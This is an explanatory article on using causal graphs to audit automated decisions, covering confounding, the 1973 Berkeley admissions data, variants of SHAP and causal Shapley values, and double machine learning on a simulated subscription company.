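# Causal graphs in explaining and auditing automated decisions: the tools, their assumptions and disputed cases

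## What a causal graph says about a decision

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable, such as a person's income or the outcome of a loan application, and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Researchers in statistics, epidemiology and economics use these graphs to work out what a change would do, using data in which nobody made that change. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew early versions a century ago. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out much of the current method in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995).

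Banks, employers, courts and public agencies now score people with computer models, and auditors have begun using causal graphs to examine those scores. Auditors want to know why a model produced a particular decision, and whether it discriminated on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or the audit forbids discrimination. Both are questions about causes. If a lender refuses more applicants from one ethnic group than from another, the reason might be a rule about ethnicity, a rule about postcodes, or differences in income that existed before anyone applied. A table of refusal rates can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to add a causal graph, and much of that graph rests on judgement because the available data can seldom confirm it.

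### Arrows and missing arrows

*A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* gives an example in which education accounts for apparent discrimination in hiring. In the example, a company hires a larger share of its non-religious applicants than of its religious ones, and people with more education are less often religious and more often hired. Education is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. To adjust for education, the review compares applicants who have the same level of it and then averages over the levels. The gap in hiring rates then disappears.

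Suppose instead that religion affects education, because some religious communities steer their members away from higher education. This reverses one arrow in the graph. Education is now a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another, and the hiring gap is an effect of religion that runs through schooling. The figures are the same, and no test of which variables are independent of which can distinguish the two graphs (such graphs are called "Markov equivalent"). But religion makes some people less likely to be hired only in the second.

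A third variable can also be a collider, which is a common effect of two others. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with either a high income or valuable collateral, and the two are unrelated in the general public. Among the bank's borrowers they are related, since a borrower with a low income must have had collateral to get the loan. Adjusting for a collider can create a correlation between its causes where none existed. Auditors often run into this because their records may cover only the people an earlier decision accepted.

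Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow stands for a *possible* direct effect, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define it in *Causal Inference*, so the effect may turn out to be large, small or next to nothing. A missing arrow means there is no direct effect at all. Pearl's opening example concerns farmers who fumigate their soil against eelworms to grow more oats. His diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the oat harvest, which means that those eelworms can harm the crop only through what is in the soil afterwards. Someone has to know a substantial amount of biology to make that claim. In a passage reproduced in *Causal Diagrams* (2018), the sociologist Felix Elwert says that the arrows present represent the analyst's ignorance and the missing ones "definitive claims of knowledge".

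Caution therefore means drawing more arrows, but each added arrow either reduces the number of effects the analyst can calculate or leaves it unchanged. A graph that allows everything to affect everything, hidden common causes included, is safe but useless for calculating effects.

### Setting a variable and observing it

A graph shows only which variables affect which. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, including a term for unmeasured influences. These equations can be used to define an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets the variable X to the value x from outside. The intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into X.

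Setting X to x differs from observing that X has the value x. In the version of the hiring example where education is a confounder, learning that an applicant is religious also provides evidence about their schooling. Making an applicant religious, if that were possible, would not change their schooling. (Whether it makes sense to speak of setting someone's race or sex is itself disputed.) The definition also assumes that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, which Wang and colleagues point out is not guaranteed. For instance, a medical treatment may alter how patients behave or report their symptoms, which changes the equation for the outcome.

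Under the right conditions an analyst can calculate the result of an intervention from ordinary records. If Z is a suitable set of variables to adjust for, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

Adjusting for Z means averaging the rate of the outcome among people with X = x across the groups z, with each group weighted by its share of the whole population. Z is suitable under Pearl's "back-door criterion" if it contains nothing that X affects and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Adjusting for a confounder or a mediator blocks the path that runs through it. A collider already blocks its path, and adjusting for it opens the path.

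The formula gives the total effect of X on Y along all causal paths. Auditors looking for discrimination usually want to split this into a direct effect, which travels along the single arrow from X to Y, and an indirect effect, which travels through mediators.

### One man's income, in three steps

Interventions concern populations, but a person refused a loan asks whether their own result would have been different. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened to the same individual if one thing had been different.

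Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example with only two variables, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A tax authority's model predicts from people's incomes how likely they are to have committed fraud. Income I runs from 0 to 1. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. The assumed graph has one arrow, from nationality to income, with the equation

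I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U,

where U stands for everything else that bears on a person's income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. To find what he would have earned as an immigrant takes three steps.

1. Abduction: work out Bob's unmeasured term from what did happen. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, his U is 0.2.
2. Action: set N to 0.
3. Prediction: calculate income again with Bob's own U. It comes to 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

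(The paper's worked steps swap the two nationality codes, but its answer is also 0.7.) This answer is specific to Bob because U is kept fixed. If U averages zero, the average income under do(N = 0) is 0.5. Bob's is higher because he earns more than most locals and, in the model, he keeps that advantage as an immigrant.

Without the arrow from nationality to income, the equation is I = 0.5 + U, so Bob's U is 0.4 and his income stays at 0.9 whatever his nationality. If the arrow stays but its effect doubles to 0.4N, Bob's U is 0 and his income as an immigrant falls to 0.5. The original model puts that income at 0.7, yet all three models fit Bob's record perfectly. Income figures for the whole country would help to choose among them, but only if we assume that no confounder contributes to the difference between locals and immigrants.

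Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and you say heads and lose. Heads and tails are equally good guesses, so intervening to change the guess has no effect on average. But this coin landed tails, so saying tails would have won you $10,000. You could not learn this from any amount of data on how often each guess wins without also knowing how the game works.

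### The program and the world

The fraud score also shows how easily an audit can confuse two different questions. If an auditor changes Bob's nationality to immigrant, leaves his income at 0.9 and reruns the model, the score stays the same because the model uses only income. If the auditor also lowers his income to 0.7, the score may well rise.

The first run shows how the model's output changes when its inputs change. Anyone with access to the model can find this out by running it, without a theory of immigration or wages. The second run uses the same program, but choosing the value 0.7 required a causal graph of how people's features affect one another in the world. An auditor who reports that "nationality has no effect on the score" is right about the program, but a reader who concludes that immigrants get the scores they would have got as locals has unknowingly assumed a causal graph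 with no arrow from nationality to income.

Which question to ask depends on what someone needs to find out. The first is useful to an engineer looking for a forbidden input, and the second to an official who wants to know whether the system passes on a disadvantage that began elsewhere. Readers are misled when a report answers one question and they think it has answered the other.

### Berkeley, 1973

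The most familiar dispute of this kind involved no program at all. For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell broke the figures down by department in 1975. Within departments, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), they found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied in greater proportion to the departments that were hard to get into. (Many retellings add that someone sued the university for bias. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion, which ended with the discovery that there had been no lawsuit.)

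Textbooks usually print figures for the six largest departments. The figures below are from *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a page of teaching notes, except for the number of men in department A, which the notes misprint.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
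| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together, these six departments admitted 44.5% of their male applicants and 30% of their female applicants, yet four of them admitted women at a higher rate than men. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Adjusting for department with the formula above, which weights each department by its share of all applicants, gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, turning the women's 14-point deficit into a 4-point advantage. Bhadane and colleagues describe another way to isolate the direct effect, proposed by Pearl, which supposes that the women keep their choice of department but write "male" on the form. At the men's admission rates for those departments, 30% of the women would get in, the same share as actually did. On this measure the direct effect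 is zero and the whole gap runs through department. The two results differ because department A, where women did best, gets much less weight when departments are weighted by the women's applications alone.

That zero is an average, and Bhadane and colleagues warn that a bias in one department can cancel an opposite bias in another. Something similar happens here, where the women's better results in departments A and D almost exactly offset their slightly worse results in C and E.

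What this implies about discrimination depends on the graph. A first graph has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. If women preferred crowded fields and the university had no hand in that preference, department is a legitimate mediator. Adjusting for it is then right, since it removes a path for which nobody in admissions is to blame, and what remains shows no bias against women. Bickel and his colleagues took this view and traced the gap to pressures on women earlier in life. A US appeals court used similar reasoning in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), where it asked whether changing only the employee's race would have changed what the employer did.

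The same three arrows could have a different history behind them. Perhaps the departments with plenty of room had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised in ways that put them off. Perhaps the university gave fewer places to the fields that women chose. Department is then a channel of discrimination, and adjusting for it removes the discrimination the audit is meant to detect. The relevant figure becomes the total effect, which is the unadjusted gap of 14 points. American law also allows for this view. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company could not show that it was related to job performance. The diploma was a mediator, and the Court held the employer responsible for the disparity that arose through it.

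We can't use any statistical method to choose between these two readings, because both rely on the same graph and the same table. They differ on why women applied where they did, which nobody recorded, and on what a university should be held responsible for.

The statistician William Kruskal made a different objection in an exchange with Bickel. An unmeasured factor might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues add technical skills that particular departments look for. Department is then a collider, because sex and the unmeasured factor both affect it. Comparing men and women within a department therefore opens a path between sex and admission that has nothing to do with how the committee treats either sex.

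An example with invented numbers shows how far this can mislead. Half the men and half the women in a field are well prepared. All the men apply to a department, but only the well-prepared women do, because the others are discouraged. The department admits 60% of well-prepared men, 20% of the other men and 40% of well-prepared women. Overall, it admits 40% of the men and 40% of the women who apply, so the table looks fair, although a well-prepared woman is only two thirds as likely to be admitted as a well-prepared man. If the department had admitted well-prepared women at the same rate as well-prepared men, it would have accepted 60% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants, and it would have looked biased against men.

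On this graph, neither adjusting for department nor leaving it out gives the direct effect. To estimate that effect, the analyst would have to measure the hidden factor and adjust for it as well as department. The total effect can still be estimated without measuring the hidden factor, because that factor does not affect anyone's sex.

If such a hidden factor is allowed, the Berkeley figures establish very little about the direct effect of being a woman on admission. Bhadane and colleagues give a formula for the range in which this effect must lie. For department A, the figures in the table give a range from 84 points against a woman to 80 points in her favour. The range is so wide because most applicants did not apply to department A, and with no limit on the hidden factor, there is no way to tell how they would have fared there.

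The same paper derives a test that could still, in principle, expose bias. For each department, the test adds two shares. The first is the share of all male applicants who both applied there and were admitted, or the same share for women if it is larger. The second is the larger of the corresponding shares for those who applied there and were rejected. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, sex must have had a direct effect on admission. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million samples of the admission probabilities consistent with the Berkeley data, found no sum above 1 in any of them, and concluded that fairness in this case is "undecidable".

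The verdict is correct under the assumptions made, but the test had no real chance of detecting discrimination. The largest sum at Berkeley is about 0.32, in department C. If that department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 0.44. Even blatant discrimination can pass when an analysis allows a hidden factor of any strength. A sensitivity analysis is more useful because it estimates how strong the hidden factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

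If a computer program had made the Berkeley decisions, an auditor could have switched the entry for sex on every form and run the program again. This would have settled whether the program used that entry, even if there were hidden factors, but it would not have explained why women applied to crowded departments.

### Three assumptions behind the answers

Any causal reading of an audit relies on three assumptions. One is that the graph's arrows are correct and that an arrow is left out only where there is no direct effect. Data can rule out some graphs. At Berkeley, 825 men and 108 women applied to department A, so a graph with no connection between sex and department would clearly not fit. But many graphs fit any given set of data, and choosing among them requires knowledge of the subject.

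Another assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders. For a total effect, this means that no unmeasured variable causes both the protected attribute and the decision. For a direct effect, the mediator and the decision must also have no unmeasured common cause, as Kruskal pointed out. Nobody can confirm this assumption from the records alone, because it is about variables that were not recorded.

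The last assumption, which statisticians call positivity, is that each group contains comparable people. Whatever the values of the variables one adjusts for, there must be some chance of finding members of both groups. Department B had 560 male applicants and 25 female ones. Its 68% admission rate for women represents 17 people, and if two of them had been rejected, the rate would have fallen by 8 points. If no women had applied, there would have been no rate to compare, and any figure that software produced for them would have come from the form of its equations.

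## SHAP: what happens to the other inputs when one is changed

An auditor can change one entry on a form and rerun the program to learn whether that entry matters for that form. But most models combine many inputs, and people usually want to know how much each one contributed to a particular score. The best-known tool for this is SHAP, a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. For a loan applicant, SHAP gives each input a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Computing them means running the model with some inputs left out. A model can't run with missing inputs, so the software has to substitute values for them, and researchers disagree about which values to use.

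### Dividing up a prediction

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be what a group S of the players would earn without the others. The players join one at a time in a random order, and we note how much the earnings rise when player i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all possible orders:

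φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every group S that leaves out i.

Here n is the number of players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two players the formula for the first is short:

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

For a model, the players are the input features, and v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the features in S. Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, a player who never changes v gets nothing, two players who always change v equally get equal shares, and the values for a combination of two games combine in the same way. As Ilya Rozenfeld (2024) points out in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, these conditions concern v and not the model, so a feature the model ignores can still get credit if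 knowing it changes v.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

The table gives the three main definitions of v(S), where f is the model, x is the applicant's values and X is the values of a person drawn at random.

| Version | v(S) | What goes into the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ] | The values found among people who share the applicant's values for S |
| Marginal | E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] | The values found among everyone, whatever their own values for S |
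| Causal | E[ f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) ] | The values people would have if someone set S to the applicant's values |

Suppose we know only that an applicant has a degree, but the model also requires an income. The conditional version of SHAP uses the incomes of graduates. The marginal version uses the incomes of the whole population. The causal version uses the incomes people would have if everyone received a degree, which can't be worked out without a causal graph.

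All three versions give the same result when the features are independent of one another, but features of real people seldom are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the value function as "often the most consequential modelling choice" and recommends that anyone reporting Shapley values name the version. However, much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional" because it intervenes on the program's inputs, and a reader could easily think this means that somebody modelled an intervention in the world.

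### An input the program ignores

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but it is hard to compute, so their software approximated it with the marginal one. Other researchers then worked on improving the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that this was a mistake because SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version.

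In their example, two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The program is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it never uses x₂. For a person whose features are both 1, the output is 1. The average output is ½, which leaves a difference of ½ to divide between the two features.

In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1. The unused feature, x₂, gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼, which is half of the credit. In general it gets x₁/2 − ¼, so it gets −¼ for a person whose inputs are both 0. In the marginal version, we set everyone's x₂ to 1 and leave their x₁ unchanged. The average output, v({2}), stays at ½, so x₂ gets zero.

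The conditional answer is wrong if the question is which inputs the program uses. But the marginal calculation runs the program on people with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, who do not exist. Using impossible people does no harm when we can read the formula, but a trained model's output for them depends on incidental details of training. Rozenfeld, who works at the bank Capital One, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland preferred the conditional version because relying on such inputs can give strongly correlated features implausibly large credits.

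A second program that reads x₂ and ignores x₁ would give every real person the same output as the first. The conditional version gives the two programs identical explanations, while the marginal version gives them opposite ones. If the law forbids the program to use x₂, an auditor needs to know which program is running, and only the marginal version shows this. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to know what information about people the scores reflect. Some researchers describe the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

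Janzing and colleagues also compared the versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found much smaller errors with the marginal version. They took the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal version computes exactly this for a linear model, so the experiment shows that the software works but doesn't establish which version is right.

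### Four graphs that fit the same data

Neither way of averaging over the data accounts for which feature affects which. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the causal version in *Causal Shapley Values* to correct this, and compared it with the others on a model that does not use its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂. Both features have an average of zero, and the average of x₂ among people with a given x₁ is αx₁.

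With α = 0.5, β = 2, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the score is 6 and the average is 0, so there are 6 points to divide.

The data are compatible with at least four graphs:

- In a chain, the first feature affects the second. Season affects temperature, for instance, in a model of bicycle hire that reads only temperature.
- In a fork, the second feature affects the first. A model of hotel bookings might read the season and ignore the temperature.
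- With a confounder, a hidden cause affects both, as a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea.
- In a cycle, each feature affects the other, which is the more common view of obesity and sleep apnoea.

The versions differ only in v({1}), the score we expect when we know only x₁. Because the model uses only x₂, v(∅) is 0 and both v({2}) and v({1,2}) are 6 in every case. The conditional version gives v({1}) = 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the first feature gets a credit of ½(2 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 1. The marginal version gives v({1}) = 0, so the first feature gets no credit. In the causal version, v({1}) is 2 if setting the first feature would change the second, as in the chain and the cycle, and 0 otherwise.

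| Credit to (x₁, x₂) | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Causal | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |

The asymmetric versions count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The chain has only one such order, with x₁ first, so x₁ gets the full 2 points.

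The marginal and conditional rows are constant because neither version uses a graph, but they aren't neutral when read as statements about the world. Heskes and colleagues prove that the causal values equal the marginal ones when hidden common causes account for all the correlation between features, and equal the conditional ones when mutual influence accounts for all of it. Rozenfeld reaches a similar result by a different argument, in which the conditional split (1, 5) is the average of (2, 4), from an arrow in one direction, and (0, 6), from an arrow in the other. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version turns correlation into causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. This is a good argument against reading conditional values as effects, but a weaker one against using them only to learn which features carry information about the score.

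### A protected attribute the program never reads

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They draw two nodes for each feature, one for the fact about the person and one for the value the program receives. The two normally match, but an engineer can change the education value without changing the person's education, and the income and age values then stay as they were. In this graph, intervening on some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the do-expression equals the marginal average. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output.

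Heskes and colleagues reply that this hides root causes, which act on the score through other features. They trained a model on bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values explain the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. With a graph in which season affects weather, the causal values attribute part of each prediction to season and explain the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain events, but say user studies should check whether it meets practitioners' needs.

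Neither argument refutes the other, because the marginal version concerns the program and the bicycle example concerns the world that supplies the program's inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate, over whether a feature that cannot change the output by itself should count as an input. An auditor can avoid the debate by deciding whether they need to know about the program or about the world that supplies its inputs.

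An example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the explanation depends on that decision. Age affects education and seniority, and education also affects seniority. The chance of a high salary is 10%, plus 50 percentage points for a degree and 30 for a senior post. Age is not in the salary formula. An older, senior employee with a degree has a 90% chance, compared with an average of 39%. Their equations divide the 51-point difference as follows.

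| | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 31 | 20 |
| Causal | 14 | 26 | 11 |

The zero shows that the formula does not use age, which an auditor could also have learned from a list of its inputs. Older and younger employees may still have different prospects. If the graph is right, the 14 points show that age matters through education and seniority. If hidden common causes explained why older employees have more degrees and senior posts, age would have no outgoing arrows and its causal credit would also be zero. Even if the 14 points are correct, they do not establish discrimination, because that also depends on whether an employer may reward degrees and seniority, the question on which the two readings of Berkeley differed.

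The 14 also understates age's total effect. Setting age alone to "older" raises the average chance by 30 points, from 39% to 69%. The Shapley formula averages over orders of the features, and in many of them education or seniority comes before age and is credited with part of age's effect. In the simple chain above, the first feature is credited with half of its effect. If the data recorded one more step between the two features, the first would be credited with only a third, because it would get credit only when it came before both of the others. Recording more detail about how a disadvantage arises can therefore shrink the protected attribute's Shapley value even though the disadvantage is unchanged. An auditor who needs the total effect should estimate it directly. SHAP's documentation warns against reading its values as the effects of real-world changes.

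### Letting causes go first

Restricting the orders is one way to keep mediators from getting this credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the condition that equally informative features get equal shares, so the analyst can give some orders more weight than others. Known causes placed first are credited with everything they predict, including what they predict through later features, while causes placed after their effects are credited only with what the effects do not already account for.

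Frye and colleagues tried the causes-first order on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race ahead of eight other features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. It accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy, a substantial share given that always guessing "no" would be right 76% of the time. Much of the information in sex had been reaching the model through marital status, working hours and occupation. These figures describe accuracy across the whole dataset, not the effect of sex on anyone's predicted income.

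To detect discrimination, Frye and colleagues reversed the order. They simulated two sets of college admissions modelled on Berkeley. In the fair set, men and women differed only in the departments they applied to, and the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. In the unfair set, men also benefited more often from referrals that the data did not record, and the college admitted 64% of men and 36% of women. Although the admission rates were nearly the same in both sets, when department was placed before gender, the credit for gender vanished in the fair set but was clearly present in the unfair one.

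The test worked because the simulation had no hidden factor of the kind Kruskal suspected at Berkeley. If there were such a factor, gender could be given credit even if the committee treated men and women identically. The auditor also has to decide beforehand that department is a legitimate reason for a difference.

Asymmetric values have another weakness, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with a program that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". The inputs play identical roles, and when the output is 1 each gets ¼. Adding an arrow with zero effect from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and ½, even though the data and the program stay the same. An extra arrow is usually the cautious choice, but here it moves all the credit to one feature. Heskes and colleagues therefore favour asymmetric values only where the order in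 time is clear, and Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert verify any causal information before using it.

### Where the graph comes from

Later work has made causal versions easier to compute, but someone still has to supply the graph. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that requires the user to order the features from causes to effects. The user groups features whose order is unknown and, for the causal version, must also state whether hidden common causes explain the correlations within each group. In the table above, (0, 6) and (1, 5) differ only in that setting.

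*Causal SHAP* (2025) infers its graph from the data instead of requiring the user to supply it. It uses the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from tests of independence. These tests can't distinguish the chain from the fork, because the two are Markov equivalent (they imply the same independences), yet they lead to different credits for the inputs.

Jung and colleagues proposed a version called do-SHAP in 2022. Causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction, using v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)], whereas do-SHAP can explain the outcome Y itself, using E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)]. An auditor might apply the first to a lender's risk score and the second to actual defaults. With n features there are up to 2ⁿ groups of them, and earlier methods needed a separate formula for each group. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model and simulate every intervention in it.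 They also skip redundant groups. If A affects Y only through B, for example, setting A changes nothing once B is set. In one test with 100 variables, explaining a single case took about 21 minutes. They acknowledge that the method assumes a known graph and is sensitive to errors in it. Hidden confounders can also make some of the required effects impossible to calculate from the data, and the procedure then has to stop.

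A single number for each feature also combines the different routes by which the feature acts. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) gives credit to each arrow, then adds up the credit for the arrows that leave a feature. This could suit an auditor who regards one route as legitimate and another as discriminatory, but it depends even more on the graph being right, since every arrow now has its own number.

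Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address a problem that arises when the predicted outcome is a cause of the features. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose, so glucose is a collider. In their equations, a reading of 140 after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate means a 93% chance of diabetes. After 100 units, the same reading means a 2% chance, because the breakfast explains the reading. Conventional Shapley values therefore show large breakfasts counting against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that large breakfasts protect against it.

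Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature under study but intervene on the others, replacing the usual difference with

E[Y given Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)].

Setting the glucose reading from outside breaks the link it created between breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. Do-SHAP would give glucose zero as well, since changing a reading does not change whether someone has diabetes. The negative credit for breakfast still correctly describes a good diagnostic program, which should discount a high reading after a large meal. Similarly, negative credit for a protected attribute may mean that the program is correcting for how that attribute distorts another input. Martin and Haufe also assume a known graph with no hidden confounders.

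Even a correct graph may not produce the explanation people expect. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks men's credit but generally rejects women without checking theirs. It approves 90% of men with good credit, 18% of women with good credit, 4.5% of men with bad credit and no women with bad credit. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. Gender and credit don't affect each other here, so ordinary and causal SHAP agree. Both assign 0.174 of her refusal to credit and 0.107 to gender, although the bank probably never checked her credit.

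Those numbers are a defensible account of what would have helped. Changing only Alice's credit to good would have given her an 18% chance, while changing only her gender would have given her 4.5%. Counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would have reversed a decision, start from comparisons like these. Urbaniak and colleagues want to know what actually blocked her. Their method also considers cases in which Alice's gender changes but she still has no failed credit check, and it gives gender a score of 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without holding that fact fixed, the same method gives credit 0.240 and gender 0.210. The analyst therefore has to supply a full causal model of the bank's procedure and choose which facts about Alice's case to hold fixed, and that choice determines whether her gender or her credit ranks first.

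## A simulated subscription business: estimating effects with causal software

SHAP's documentation uses an invented subscription company to illustrate its warning about real-world effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues wrote the equations that determine whether each customer renews, so they know the true effect of everything the company does. They generated 10,000 customers, trained a model to predict renewals from eight features, and compared its SHAP values with the true effects. Auditors almost never know the true effects, so the simulation is useful for testing causal software.

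### What the predictive model gets wrong

The equations include how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into, but the model never receives either variable. Five of the eight features show the range of results.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Product need, a hidden confounder |
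| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Product need, a hidden confounder |
| Ad spend | More ads, more renewals | None | Monthly usage and time since the last upgrade, both measured confounders |
| Sales calls | Increase, but too small | Increase | Interactions with the customer, a mediator |
| Regional economy | Increase | Increase | No error |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs, report a larger share of them and renew more often. In the equations, reporting a bug has no effect on renewals, and running into one slightly reduces them. But need is not among the model's inputs, so its predictions rely on bug reports as a proxy for need.

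The apparent effect of discounts is misleading for the same reason, since salespeople offer the largest ones to customers who seem uninterested. In the simulation's equations, ten more points of discount raise an even chance of renewing by about one percentage point. But customers who got ten points more also needed the product less, by about two thirds of a standard deviation on average, and that alone lowers the chance of renewing by about 20 percentage points.

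The company spends its advertising money on heavy users and on customers who come up for renewal soon after an upgrade, and both groups renew more often anyway. The model was built with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees and favours simple solutions, so it can use ad spend as a summary of the other two features. Mistaking this for an effect of advertising is more dangerous than the mistake about bugs because it looks plausible, and a manager who would never add bugs to keep customers might raise the advertising budget.

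Sales calls increase renewals. About an eighth of their effect is direct, two fifths comes through other interactions with the customer, and nearly half comes through product need, which calls increase. The model attributes much of this effect to interactions. It estimates the economy's effect correctly because the economy is independent of every other feature, including hidden ones.

The model can still predict renewals well. Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew, and someone forecasting next year's revenue can use that correlation.

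### Double machine learning

Double machine learning adjusts for many measured confounders at once without assuming that their effects are linear. EconML, a Python package that began at Microsoft Research, implements it. For ad spend, the method has three steps.

1. Train a model to predict each customer's ad spend from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual figure.
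2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Fit a line that predicts what is left of renewal from what is left of ad spend. Its slope is the estimated effect.

Suppose the first model predicts that the company will spend 0.6 on advertising to a customer, and the company spends 0.8. The second model predicts a 70% chance that the customer will renew, and the customer does. Counting renewal as 1, the actual values exceed the predictions by 0.2 for spending and 0.3 for renewal. If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than predicted should also renew more often than predicted.

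The algebra is short. Let D be ad spend, Y renewal and X the measured confounders, and suppose that

Y = θD + g(X) + ε and D = m(X) + V,

where θ is the effect we want, g and m can have any shape, and ε and V are noise. Let ℓ(X) be the average of Y among customers with the same X, which equals θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting it from Y removes g:

Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + ε.

The analyst therefore never needs to know g, only to predict D and Y well. Subtracting the predictions from both sides limits the bias caused by prediction errors. If the analyst adjusted only renewal, an error in that adjustment could bias θ directly. When both are adjusted, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so two errors of about a tenth cause a bias of about a hundredth. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) calls this property Neyman orthogonality. The software also uses "cross-fitting",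 which predicts each customer's figures with models trained on other customers to avoid overfitting to that customer's own data. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) explains that this allows the method to use a much broader range of prediction models.

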